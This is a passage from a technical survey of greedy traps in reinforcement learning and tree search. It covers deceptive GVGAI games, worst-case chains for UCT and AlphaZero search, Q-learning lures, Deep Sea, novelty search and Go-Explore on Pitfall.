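In the published rules of *WaferThinMints*, the exit wins the game but gives no points, so it attracts agents only because they value winning. One objection is that an agent designed for a contest that puts wins first may be doing what its programmer wanted when it takes a quick win, in which case nobody has deceived it. Anderson and colleagues note that the different ranking method may explain some of the differences between their results and the official ones.

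The objection doesn't apply to *SisterSaviour*, where killing a hostage is a mistake by either standard because it forfeits both the win and the larger score.

It is strongest in *Butterflies*, where waiting risks the win. In the 2016 study, the sample genetic algorithm averaged 9.7 points more than YBCriber but lost 5.6 percent of its games, while YBCriber lost none. The extra points make up for those losses only if a win is worth less than about 173 points (9.7 divided by 0.056). Anderson's thesis describes a formula in which a win counts for 10,000 points. An agent using such a formula would be right to finish quickly unless it could guard a cocoon with almost no risk of losing.

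The objection is weaker in *WaferThinMints*. An agent with a forward model can predict that the tenth mint is fatal, so it can eat nine and then leave with little danger. It wins whether it leaves early or after nine mints, but the competition breaks ties in wins by score, so leaving early is a mistake even under the competition's rules.

Whether an early exit is also a mistake by the agent's own measure depends on how the agent values a win. Suppose it adds 1,000 to its score for winning. Leaving with nine mints is then worth 1,009 and leaving with two is worth 1,002, so leaving early is a mistake. A short horizon can still cause it. An agent that looks ten moves ahead will go for another mint only if it can eat the mint and reach the exit within those ten moves. For any mint further away, its search finds a few points and no win, compared with more than 1,000 for leaving now. This makes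 the early exit a true greedy trap, and the large bonus strengthens it.

The formula in the thesis, by contrast, returns 10,000 for any win, whatever the score, so an agent that uses it has no reason to eat any mints before leaving. The agent pursues its goal correctly. The formula is at fault, just as a discount factor would be if the programmer set it too low. Anderson and colleagues do not report how most of the 2018 agents valued wins, so the 15 agents that failed because of the exit may include both kinds.

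The designers had reasons for looking beyond wins. Anderson watched a person play all the competition's games and noticed that a win did not always come with the highest score. Anderson questions whether an agent that wins with a poor score is as desirable as one that scores very well but wins less often. The thesis also cites a precedent from a *Super Mario* competition, where one entry did extremely well by searching for an efficient route to the right-hand side of the screen. The organisers had wanted to test more than that, so they added levels that trapped any agent whose only aim was to get there.

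These are good reasons to measure score, but they don't show that every low-scoring win involves deception. Anderson also suggests that the reward structure should not greatly affect a truly general agent. This goes too far, because rewards are how an agent is supposed to know its task. If the designer makes an early exit worth more than all the mints, a capable agent should leave early. It would have been fairer to tell the agents in *WaferThinMints* to maximise total points, the measure used to judge them, and then check whether they still left before eating nine mints.

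## The D-chain: a tree that defeats Monte Carlo search

The 2018 agents that used Monte Carlo tree search rarely took the better path on the first level of *DeceptiCoins*, and the published counts don't show why. The D-chain is a decision tree that two mathematicians designed as a bad case for this kind of search. It is much simpler than *DeceptiCoins*, so we can work out exactly why the search fails on it.

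### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures, one trial at a time. The root of the tree is the current situation, each branch is an action, and each node is the situation that an action leads to. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) gives the four phases of a trial:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program picks one action after another until it reaches the edge of the tree built so far.
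2. Expansion: it adds a new node there.
3. Simulation: it estimates what the new node is worth, often by playing random moves to the end of the game.
4. Backpropagation: it adds the result to the total of every node on the path back to the root, and adds one to each node's visit count.

When time runs out, the program recommends the action at the root that looks best.

The most common selection rule is UCT (Upper Confidence Bounds applied to Trees). It gives each action a score and picks the action with the highest:

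score = W/n + c√(ln N / n)

n is the number of trials that took the action, W is their total reward, N is the number of trials that reached the node where the program is choosing, and c is a constant, often √2. The first term is the action's average reward. The second is a bonus that shrinks each time the program tries the action and slowly grows while it tries others. An untried action has an infinite score, so the program tries every action at least once.

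Suppose 1,000 trials have reached a node. In 900 of them the program took action A, which averaged 0.9, and in 100 it took action B, which averaged 0.7. A scores 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 and B scores 0.7 + 0.37 = 1.07, so the next trial takes B. If B's average doesn't change, A's score passes B's after about 33 more trials of B.

The bonus comes from the theory of slot machines, where each machine pays out at random around a fixed average. As Coquelin and Munos (2007) point out in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, an action's average reward in a tree isn't fixed, because it depends on choices further down that change as the search goes on. The score is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what an action can yield.

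### Ten exits and a better ending

The D-chain has D steps, and at each one the agent can leave or continue. Leaving earns a reward of 1 − 1/D at the first step, 1 − 2/D at the second, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing earns nothing until the end of the chain, where the reward is 1. With D = 10, the rewards for leaving are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on, and the agent can earn more than 0.9 only by continuing ten times in a row.

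Leaving the chain during the search is reversible, because the next trial starts again at the root. The agent commits only when it acts on the search's recommendation. But until a trial reaches the end of the chain, the evidence for that recommendation is misleading, because each step reveals a worse exit than the one before and leaving at once looks best.

### Counting visits back from the end

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an error in Coquelin and Munos's original proof. The argument is easiest to follow for polynomial UCT, a variant with the bonus √(√N / n). It explores more than ordinary UCT because it replaces ln N with √N, which grows much faster.

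Consider the trial that reaches the end for the first time. The program went on at every node, so at every node going on must have scored at least as high as leaving. At step d, leaving has an average of exactly 1 − d/D. Going on has an average of at most 1 − (d+1)/D, because no earlier trial has found the reward of 1 and the best exit further along pays no more than that. Going on is therefore behind by at least 1/D, and its bonus has to make up the difference:

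√(√N / n) ≥ 1/D, which means N ≥ (n/D²)²

N is the number of visits to a node on the chain, and n is the number of visits to the next node. Ignoring the division by D⁴, a node must be visited n² times for the next node to be visited n times.

We can rewrite the inequality as N/D⁴ ≥ (n/D⁴)². If n is larger than D⁴, the ratio at least squares at every step back towards the root and soon becomes enormous. If n is smaller than D⁴, squaring makes the ratio smaller, and the inequality gives no useful bound.

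Coquelin and Munos started squaring near the end of the chain, from a node with only two visits. They also added up the exponents of D as 1 + 2 + 3 + … instead of 1 + 2 + 4 + …, where each term is double the last. Their proof appeared to show that a chain of 20 steps needs at least 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ trials, but with the correct sum the bound is less than one trial.

Orseau and Munos use a weaker inequality for the lower part of the chain. Going on has a lower average reward than leaving, so the program can choose it only if its bonus is at least as large as the bonus for leaving. This requires that the program has tried going on no more often than leaving, so each node has at least twice as many visits as the next. Working back from near the end of the chain, the count grows by doubling from 1 to more than D⁴, and then by squaring.

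For a chain of 32 steps, D⁴ is 2²⁰. Doubling gives at least 2²¹ visits to the node ten steps from the root, and the minimum then grows like this:

| Steps from the root | Minimum visits |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2²¹ |
| 9 | 2²² |
| 8 | 2²⁴ |
| 7 | 2²⁸ |
| 6 | 2³⁶ |
| 5 | 2⁵² |
| 0 | 2¹⁰⁴⁴ |

Orseau and Munos's final formula, which omits a factor of D⁴ for simplicity, gives 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) trials. Breadth-first search, which ignores rewards and searches a full binary tree level by level, needs about 2³² (4.3 billion) steps.

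### The same argument for UCT and AlphaZero

Ordinary UCT does even worse, because its bonus grows only with the logarithm of N. With c = √2, the bonus covers the gap of 1/D only if N ≥ e^(n/(2D²)), so the visits each node needs grow exponentially with the next node's visits. On a chain of 16 steps, doubling gives at least 16,384 visits to the first node after the root. The root then needs at least e³² trials, about 8 × 10¹³, although a full binary tree of that depth has only 65,536 endpoints.

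On a chain of 32 steps, the node 14 steps from the root needs at least 131,072 visits. The node before it needs e⁶⁴ visits, and the one before that needs a number of visits with more than 10²⁴ digits. Each of the twelve remaining steps to the root applies another exponential to the number of visits.

AlphaZero is a program that plays Go, chess and shogi. *Minibal* (2026) describes how the program's neural network guides the search by estimating each position's value and giving each move a prior, a weight for how promising the move looks before the search tries it. The AlphaZero bonus is c√N / (n + 1), where c includes the prior. The same argument gives N ≥ (n/cD)². The required visit count now starts to roughly square at each step towards the root once a node has more than (cD)² visits, instead of D⁴. The count reaches this threshold closer to the end of the chain, so it squares more times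 before the root.

The table gives the minimum number of trials according to Orseau and Munos's formulas, with the approximate cost of breadth-first search for comparison.

| Steps in the chain | Breadth-first search | Polynomial UCT | AlphaZero rule, c = 2 | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2²⁰ | 2 | 2²⁵⁶ | 4 nested exponentials |
| 25 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁶ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 8 nested exponentials |
| 32 | 2³² | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ | 14 nested exponentials |

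These values differ from the paper's examples, which don't follow from its formulas. For instance, the paper gives 2¹⁰²⁴ for polynomial UCT at 25 steps. The polynomial UCT formula is weak for short chains. At 20 steps, doubling alone gives a better bound of 2¹⁹, which is still less than breadth-first search needs. At 25 steps, applying the two inequalities one node at a time gives about 2⁴¹.

This is consistent with the claim that UCT eventually finds the best action, since that can take a very long time. However, according to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), later researchers found that the original analysis of UCT was incorrect because it assumed a kind of independence that doesn't hold in practice. They instead proved convergence for polynomial bonuses in environments without randomness.

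### A small loss and a long search

On a chain of 32 steps, the first exit pays 0.969, so an agent that leaves there loses only about 3 percent of the best possible reward. This makes the D-chain a mild greedy trap, but it is a severe test of search because finding the best reward takes an enormous number of trials.

The proof would still hold if the loss were large, however. It depends on the gap between one exit and the next, and the size of the final reward doesn't affect it because the program hasn't seen that reward yet. If the final reward were 100 and nothing else changed, the program would take just as long to reach it.

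A trap doesn't need a series of exits. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) analyses a binary tree with a single small reward on one side of the first choice and a reward of 1 deep on the other side. If the small reward is 0.1 and the large one is 20 steps down, a search using the AlphaZero rule with equal priors needs at least 2.7 billion trials, while breadth-first search needs at most 2.1 million steps. This tree is much closer to an ordinary greedy trap than the D-chain is, and it still slows the search severely, although the number of trials grows only as the square of the number of steps breadth-first search needs.

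The AlphaZero results apply to the selection rule, not to a trained system. Orseau and Munos give both actions the same prior and use the plain average reward instead of the network's estimates. A network that had learned to favour going on could reach the end much sooner, while one trained on problems where leaving early was the better choice might take even longer.

The proof also assumes that the program leaves whenever the two scores are equal, as they are at a node it has never visited. If it continued instead, its first trial could reach the end. But UCT can fail without this assumption. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024) ran a version that chooses at random among untried actions. On a chain of ten steps, it settled for the exit worth 0.9 whatever exploration constant they used.

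The most important assumption is that the program keeps returning to branches it has already finished. A bare chain of 32 steps has only 33 possible outcomes, so a program that crossed off each exit after one visit would find the end within 33 trials. Orseau and Munos rule this out by making the tree infinite, so that no branch is ever finished. *Amplifying Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Focusing on the Unknown* (2024) presents a possible remedy, a search that concentrates on unexplored parts of the tree. Its tests include a chain where the agent must choose correctly several times in a row, but not the D-chain.

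All these bounds describe a worst case, and UCT often does well elsewhere. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) found that UCT consistently beat minimax, the traditional search method for two-player games, when neither had game-specific knowledge.

### Searches that reach the end

Coquelin and Munos also proposed several remedies. One of them, Flat-UCB, gives each node the highest score among the nodes below it instead of its own average. An untried outcome at the end of the chain then keeps the score of every node above it high, so the search can't go long without trying it. But the search may have to try every endpoint, and a full tree has 2^D of them.

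Root-LTS, a method by Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, in effect starts a separate search at every node and divides its effort among these searches by weight. If each node's weight is its reward and the root's weight is 1, the exits of a 32-step chain take at most about 94 percent of the effort. The search from the root gets the rest and reaches the end within 1.4 × 10¹¹ node visits, about 33 times as many as breadth-first search needs.

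Root-LTS can also benefit when an early reward is a useful hint. If the largest reward lies 32 steps down, below the halfway exit, Root-LTS needs at most about 4.3 million visits. Orseau and colleagues caution that these examples don't show that it is better than Monte Carlo search in general, particularly in games with opponents or randomness.

Painter and colleagues attribute UCT's weakness to its objective. UCT is designed to lose as little reward as possible over all its trials, which makes sense for a gambler who pays for every pull of a slot machine. In a simulator, a bad trial uses only computing time, and the search is judged by its final recommendation. The search can therefore try unpromising actions far more often.

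Painter and colleagues compared UCT with three methods that choose actions at random, favouring those with higher estimated values. A setting called the temperature controls the strength of this preference. At a high temperature the choice is almost uniform, and at a low one the search nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate. MENTS, an earlier method, also adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the search's choices are. They introduced the other two methods, BTS, which has no such bonus, and DENTS, in which the bonus fades as the search proceeds.

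They also ran a control, a ten-step chain whose end pays only 0.5, so that leaving at once for 0.9 is correct.

| Method | 10 steps, end pays 1 | 10 steps, end pays 0.5 | 20 steps, end pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | 0.9 at every setting | 0.9 at every setting | Not reported |
| MENTS | 1 at high temperatures | 0.5 at high temperatures | 1 at high temperatures |
| BTS | 1 with a high temperature or more random exploration | 0.9 at every setting | Did not find the 1 |
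| DENTS | Similar to BTS, slightly faster | Similar to BTS | 1 with hand-picked settings |

The control shows that MENTS can reach the end of the chain for the wrong reason. Continuing keeps more options open than leaving, so it earns a larger entropy bonus. At a temperature of 1, MENTS assigns a value of 2.74 to continuing and 0.9 to leaving, even when the reward at the end is only 0.5. Like the exploring agent in *SisterSaviour*, it passes up the early reward without comparing the two rewards correctly. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 corrects its behavior on the control, but MENTS then has difficulty finding the reward of 1 on the original chain unless it gets extra random exploration.

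BTS and DENTS pass the control because they base their recommendation on reward alone. They struggle with longer chains because a program choosing at random reaches the end of a twenty-step chain only about once in a million trials, roughly a thousandth as often as on a ten-step chain. DENTS solved the longer chain after the researchers set its temperature, entropy bonus and random exploration separately, which is hard to do when the problem's answer is unknown.

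These methods can also work well outside artificial chains. BTS and DENTS each played 100 games of Go against a search using the AlphaZero rule, winning 57 and 58 respectively. All three searches had the same neural networks and five seconds per move, but BTS and DENTS ran more than four times as many trials, so better exploration may not be the reason they won.

The most recent test, in *Boltzmann-based Exploration for Robust Decentralized Multi-Agent Planning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), involves several agents planning together. It compares Dec-MCTS, a UCT-based method, with the paper's own CB-MCTS, which chooses actions at random much as DENTS does. Each agent builds its own tree, and two agents that choose the same sequence earn no more than one would alone.

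With two agents and ten steps, CB-MCTS found the best joint plan at all 64 combinations of settings, while Dec-MCTS found it only with a large exploration bonus and a long memory for past trials. With three agents, or with twenty steps, Dec-MCTS got stuck at every setting tested, while CB-MCTS still found the best plan.

Nguyen and colleagues also lowered the exit rewards on the twenty-step chain. They describe the reduction as 30 percent, but by their formula the reward at the first exit fell from 0.95 to about 0.5. Dec-MCTS still got stuck, so the failure isn't limited to chains where leaving early sacrifices almost no reward.

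They argue that Dec-MCTS will never find the end of a long enough chain. It gives older trials less and less weight. For one of the settings tested, this caps the effective number of visits to any node at 100, and finding the end of a long chain requires more. However, their proof starts its series of exponentials from a single visit, as Coquelin and Munos did, so it has the gap that Orseau and Munos repaired. The experimental results don't depend on the proof.

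The extra exploration hurts performance when rewards are plentiful. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the methods on a simulated task where a team of vehicles inspects oil rigs and almost every route earns a reward. A version of CB-MCTS without the entropy bonus performed best, doing 5 to 10 percent better than Dec-MCTS.

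## A near goal and a far goal: when a learner stops exploring

On the D-chain, the search ran in a simulator, so it could return to the root after every trial. A learning agent that plays a game repeatedly can also start over. Taking the small early reward rules out the larger one for the rest of that attempt, but both are available again on the next. Such an agent stays in a greedy trap because of its own policy, which can settle on the small reward before the agent has seen enough of the alternative.

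### Q-learning and random moves

Q-learning is one of the simplest learning algorithms. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. This number estimates the return from taking that action and then playing as well as possible. After every move, the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the new situation, and "max" picks the highest entry in the table for s′. The learning rate α scales each correction. If the move ends the attempt, the max term is zero.

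Suppose every entry starts at 0, α is 0.1, and the agent steps onto a goal worth 0.25. The entry for that last move rises to 0.025, but the entries for earlier moves rise only when the agent makes those moves again. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, describes this as value flowing backwards from the goal, one square per visit.

An agent that always chose the highest entry would rarely try anything new. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent moves at random with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. Designers often start with ε at 1, so that every move is random, and lower it as the estimates improve.

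Random play usually reaches a nearby reward, the lure, long before a distant one. The table entries leading to the lure rise above zero while the rest stay at zero, so the agent's non-random moves head for the lure. Meanwhile ε, the probability of making a random move, falls. If there are four actions and reaching the larger reward takes five particular moves in a row that the agent no longer favours, fully random play makes those moves once in 1,024 tries. With ε at 0.01, the chance is about one in 10 trillion.

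Q-learning estimates the value of each move as if the agent will play as well as possible afterward, so random moves don't make a distant reward look worse. They only affect whether the agent finds it, unlike in the gate example, where the agent's random moves could justify taking the lure.

In an example from Jueng's teaching tool, an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares to a goal worth 10 points, eight moves from the start. Two pits are only four moves from the start, and falling into one normally loses the agent 10 points and ends the attempt. When Jueng changed the pits to give 5 points instead, the agent headed for a pit in all ten runs. The goal was still the better choice. With the tool's discount factor of 0.95 and small penalty for each step, the goal is worth 6.38 from the start and a pit about 4.0.

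If a pit gives 20 points, the agent behaves the same way, but that behavior is now optimal. Jueng tells the two cases apart by computing the best policy directly, which is easy on such a small grid, and comparing it with the agent's behavior.

### Two goals on a frozen lake

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind in *Reward Inflation*. They used FrozenLake, a standard practice problem in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. The ice is slippery, so the agent often slides sideways instead of moving in the direction it chose.

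The agent starts in one corner of an eight-by-eight grid. A goal worth 0.25 is five steps away, and a goal worth 1.0 is 14 steps away in the opposite corner. No other square gives a reward. An attempt ends when the agent reaches either goal, falls into a hole or takes 200 steps, so taking the small reward rules out the large one for that attempt.

The agents learned by Q-learning for two million steps, with every Q-value starting at zero. In one condition, ε, the chance of a random move, fell steadily from 1 to 0.01 over the first million steps and then stayed there. In the other, it fell over the full two million steps, which gave the agent about twice as many random moves. The researchers then turned off the random moves and ran 1,000 more attempts. They counted a run as trapped if the agent reached the small goal more often than the large one.

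Lee and colleagues built the test to look for a side effect of reward inflation, their method of multiplying rewards by a factor that grows during training. At 10 percent inflation, for example, a reward counts for 10 percent more after every 100,000 steps. They ran each combination of settings 32 times.

| Inflation per 100,000 steps | Reward multiplier at the end | Trapped, ε falls over 1 million steps | Trapped, ε falls over 2 million steps |
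|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 18.8% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.2 | 15.6% | 0% |
| 5% | 2.7 | 31.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 6.7 | 28.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 3,325 | 93.8% | 59.4% |
| 100% | about 1 million | 100% | 96.9% |

Without inflation, six of the 32 agents with the faster schedule ended up trapped. Discounting does not explain this, because the large goal was still worth more to them. Ignoring slips, the small goal is worth 0.25γ⁴ and the large one γ¹³, where γ is the discount factor, so the large one is better when γ⁹ exceeds 0.25, or γ is above about 0.857. These agents used 0.99, which makes the large goal worth 0.88 and the small one 0.24. Slips and holes reduce both values, but none of the 32 agents that used the slower schedule, with the same discount factor and on the same ice, favoured the small goal.

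The faster schedule clearly led to more trapped runs. Across the four lowest inflation levels, 30 of 128 runs were trapped with the faster schedule and none with the slower one. The differences among those four levels are much less certain. Going from 0 to 10 percent inflation added three trapped runs out of 32, which could easily be chance.

Lee and colleagues don't report how often each agent reached the large goal during training. Some trapped agents may never have reached it, while others may have reached it too rarely to learn its value. Their definition of a trapped agent also misses agents that never reach either goal.

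### Why inflation closed the trap

Inflation gives recent rewards more weight than old ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that this makes an agent more susceptible to misleading rewards, but they don't explain how. A likely explanation is that the agent's estimates become outdated. The large goal's reward is four times the small goal's. At 50 percent inflation, rewards quadruple in about 342,000 steps, so by then the small goal's reward is as large as the large goal's was at the start of that period. If the agent hasn't returned to the large goal in the meantime, its estimates for that route still reflect the earlier, smaller rewards.

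At 10 percent inflation, rewards take about 1.45 million steps to quadruple, which is most of the training run. At 5 percent, they take longer than the whole run. This fits the sharp jump in trapping between 10 and 50 percent. It also explains why a slower decline in ε helps, since an agent that keeps exploring will revisit the large goal and update its estimates. At 100 percent inflation, rewards quadruple in only 200,000 steps, and even the slower decline failed in 31 of 32 runs.

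These rates are far above the 2 percent that Lee and colleagues use in their main experiments, where inflation generally improved learning. On a version of the lake without the small goal, 50 percent inflation raised the success rate from 48 to 58 percent. With the small goal present, the same rate trapped 30 of 32 agents, so a test without the small goal would have made 50 percent inflation look like an improvement.

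Exploring for longer also has a drawback, because each random move may be useless. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) analyses agents whose ε never changes. An agent that explores enough to reach a distant reward also steps away from it at the same rate, so the best ε is an intermediate value. When the distant reward is too small or too far away, the best ε is zero, and the agent should not look for that reward.

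### Deep Sea: a small charge for every correct step

As the far goal gets farther away, waiting for random moves to reach it becomes impractical. Ian Osband and colleagues designed the Deep Sea problem to show this, and used it in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017).

Deep Sea is an N × N grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row with each step, moving either left or right as it goes. *ISL* (2019) lists the usual rewards: 0 for a step left, −0.01/N for a step right, and an additional 1 for reaching the bottom right corner. The agent can reach that corner only by going right every time, for a total reward of about 0.99. The action that means "right" is set at random for each square, so the agent can't succeed by repeating one action.

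The agent is drawn left because going left avoids a tiny penalty. A single step left puts the prize out of reach for the rest of the attempt. Until the agent finds the prize, it has only lost points by going right.

Random play finds the prize with probability (1/2)^N, or about once in a million attempts when N is 20. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) gives a lower bound on the order of 2^N attempts for ε-greedy exploration. Learning can make the prize even harder to find. An agent that has learned about the charge in every square and moves at random 10 percent of the time goes right on only 5 percent of its steps. Its chance of going right 20 times in a row is about one in 10²⁶.

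Osband and colleagues' solution, randomized value functions, makes the agent explore with a consistent plan. At the start of each attempt, the agent randomly draws one set of value estimates compatible with its experience and follows it until the attempt ends. Estimates for squares it has never visited vary widely, so it eventually draws a set that places a high value on the lower right and keeps going right for many steps to get there. If it finds nothing, the estimates for those squares vary less and the agent tries somewhere else. The number of attempts needed grows more slowly than exponentially with N.

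Bootstrapped DQN applies the idea to neural networks. It trains several networks on different samples of the agent's experience and uses one of them to choose the actions for a whole attempt. It was the only agent to score well on Deep Sea in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

The drawback is that the agent must train and store several networks instead of one. The networks also need a source of disagreement besides the data. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), which tests a single-network alternative on grids up to size 50, points out that resampling early experience doesn't help if none of it contains a reward. Every sample then suggests that there is no reward. The designer has to build in some prior expectation that unvisited squares might be valuable.

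Some published successes may be overstated. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that in the standard version of Deep Sea, a network's random starting values often favour the correct action, which makes methods like Bootstrapped DQN look better than they are.

An agent can also find the prize without learning to get it. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) ran A2C, the algorithm from the *DeceptiCoins* study, on a grid of depth 14 for about 12,000 attempts. A2C reached the prize at least once in 12 of 15 runs, but its success rate was zero by the end of training. Random play would find the prize at least once in about half of such runs. A2C may therefore have seen the better coins on the large level of *DeceptiCoins*, even though it failed there.

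### Ignoring the reward

Novelty search goes further and stops using the misleading reward. Lehman and Stanley developed it in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) for evolutionary algorithms, which breed from the best members of a population. They tested it on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze.

The natural score for a robot in a maze is how close it ends up to the goal. Lehman and Stanley designed two mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal, so a robot that stops in one scores well. To do better, later robots have to take a route that at first leaves them further from the goal. A population bred for closeness fills up with robots that go into the dead ends and loses the ones that were heading the right way.

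Novelty search instead breeds from the robots whose behavior is most unusual. The designer first chooses a way to describe behavior, such as the place where a robot ends up. A robot's novelty is then its average distance from the k most similar behaviors, both in the current population and in a permanent archive of earlier discoveries:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Once several robots have gone into a dead end, another robot earns very little for going there. The population spreads out through the maze, and the program checks whether each robot has reached the goal.

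In both mazes, novelty search needed far fewer trials to find a solution than the search for closeness did. It nearly always succeeded in the harder maze, where the search for closeness almost always failed.

It can do this because a maze has only so many places where a robot can end up. Lehman and Stanley say that the method suits problems where behavior has an intuitive description and natural limits. With a poor description, the search can spend its time on differences that don't matter. Novelty search also doesn't favor large rewards over small ones. On the frozen lake it would probably visit both goals, but something else would have to compare their rewards.

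### Pitfall, where standing still is safe

In the Atari game *Pitfall*, an explorer collects treasure in a jungle. Its 255 rooms contain only 32 treasures, while many actions lose a few points. Learning agents responded much as they would in Deep Sea. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that stood still or moved back and forth near the start. Under the usual test conditions, which include some randomness, no earlier agent had scored above zero without human demonstrations.

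Some of those agents earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, a method called intrinsic motivation. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest it failed for two reasons, which they call detachment and derailment. In detachment, an agent may use up the bonus on the way to a promising area, get drawn elsewhere, and then have no incentive to go back. In derailment, the agent tries to return by a long route that allows few mistakes, but rarely arrives because it keeps making random moves along the way.

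The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the game to that point, and explores from there with random actions for 100 frames. It saves any new situations, along with the routes to them, and then repeats. There are far too many situations to save them all, so it groups similar ones into "cells" and keeps only one per cell.

When the program formed cells from a shrunken image of the screen, it reached 22 rooms of *Pitfall* and found no treasure. After the researchers based the cells on the explorer's position and room number instead, it found all 255 rooms, and its best routes averaged 70,264 points.

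Such a route is a fixed list of actions that fails as soon as anything in the game changes. A second phase trains a neural network, starting near the end of a route and moving the starting point back as the network improves. This didn't work for the full-length routes, but with shorter ones the networks averaged 59,494 points out of a maximum of 112,000. The second phase took an average of 8.2 billion frames and four and a half days.

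In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), an improved version scored 102,571 on *Pitfall* when given its position and room number. Without them it scored 6,954, slightly above the human average of 6,463. Most of its success thus depended on people telling it which differences between situations mattered.

Go-Explore also needs a game it can save and restore, and the 2019 version explored with the game's randomness switched off. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that removing the randomness creates a new kind of deception. Suppose the agent has to cross a busy highway and there is a bridge some way off. If the traffic is the same every time, the agent will eventually find a way to run straight across. It will keep that route because it is shorter than going over the bridge, although no policy could follow it safely in real traffic.

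### The 2026 record and what it leaves open

In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) report that their program averaged 101,972 points on *Pitfall* without being given positions or room numbers, nearly 15 times Go-Explore's score under the same restriction.

The program GowU runs 128 copies of *Pitfall* in four groups. Each copy makes short bursts of mostly repeated random actions. When a copy fails, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the group's current winner, which is the surviving copy with the most points. If several are tied, the winner is the one in the least familiar situation. Since rewards are rare, ties are common and unfamiliarity usually determines the winner. A copy that stands still loses no points, but its surroundings soon become familiar and it stops winning.

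The approach still requires saving and restoring the game. Exploration took up to 600 million frames per run, and training a network on the resulting routes took another 15 to 20 billion. During exploration in *Pitfall*, the researchers also helped the agent a little by counting any loss of points as a failure and disabling the game's 20-minute timer.

This is an impressive result against rewards that discourage exploration, but it doesn't show that GowU can escape a greedy trap. Mhammedi and Cohan designed GowU for problems where progress remains possible from any situation that isn't bound to end in failure. In the first example, the agent behind the gate is safe but can earn nothing more. The first copy to take the lure would have 1 point and become the winner. Under its published rules, GowU would then move every group with a lower score to the same place. It backs up only when all the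 copies in a group fail, and no copy would fail behind the gate.

Go-Explore should do better at the gate, because it keeps the junction in its archive and never reduces the chance of returning there to zero. However, when it finds a higher-scoring way to reach a cell, it replaces the saved situation. If cells in *SisterSaviour* were based only on position, a situation with a dead hostage and 2 points would replace one at the same position with every hostage alive and no points. The archive could gradually lose every situation from which the player can still defeat the scorpion. Ecoffet and colleagues saw a milder form of this in *Pitfall*, where exploration stalled below the maximum score because no saved situation led to a better one.

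## Flower and the marshmallow test: rewards that grow if left alone

In *Flower*, another game from the 2018 suite, the lure and the larger reward are the same object at different ages. In the earlier traps they were separate, such as two groups of coins, or a hostage and a scorpion. The level has one seed, which is worth 0 points at first and grows into a full flower worth 10. The player can pick it at any age, and it then starts again from 0. The aim is to collect as many points as possible before time runs out.

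*Flower* fits the definition of a greedy trap only loosely, because an early pick doesn't shut the player out of larger rewards later. Picking a young flower uses up only that flower, and the player can let the next one grow. But the player never gets the growing time back, so each early pick loses a little reward, and these losses add up over the game.

The marshmallow test, which psychologists devised for children, offers a similar choice only once, because taking the small reward ends the test. Researchers have recently given a version of it to language models.

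### When to pick

The best age for picking is the one that earns the most points per step over many harvests:

points per step = v(t) / (t + c)

Here t is the flower's age when the player picks it, v(t) is its value at that age, and c is the number of steps per harvest in which the flower doesn't grow.

The table shows the result for an imaginary flower that reaches 10 points after 30 steps. In the last column, the flower's value jumps to 1 point at step 10, 3 at step 20 and 10 at step 30.

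| Age when picked | Steady growth, no lost time | Steady growth, 5 steps lost | Uneven stages, no lost time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 20 steps | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 30 steps | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 40 steps | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

If a flower's value grows at a constant rate and picking takes no time, the agent loses nothing by picking early, because three small harvests take as long as one large one and earn the same total. It loses reward only if it leaves a flower unpicked after it has stopped growing.

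Picking early does lose points if each pick takes time, because a player who picks often loses that time often. It loses more if the flower grows in uneven stages, with most of the value arriving at the end. If the stages were even, with the flower gaining 5 points at step 15 and another 5 at step 30, a player who picked at exactly step 15 would again lose nothing.

Judging by the published rules, picking early seems to earn less both because it wastes time and because the growth stages are uneven. Anderson and colleagues counted a run as rational if it scored at least 30 points, which they explain is possible only if the player lets the flower reach at least its second stage each time. Picking at the first stage must therefore earn much less per step. In the 2019 version, according to Bontrager and colleagues, a new flower starts to grow only when the agent leaves the square. An agent that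 steps off and straight back on therefore wastes about half its time, while one that waits wastes almost none. Neither paper gives the length or value of each stage, so the exact amount an impatient agent loses is unknown.

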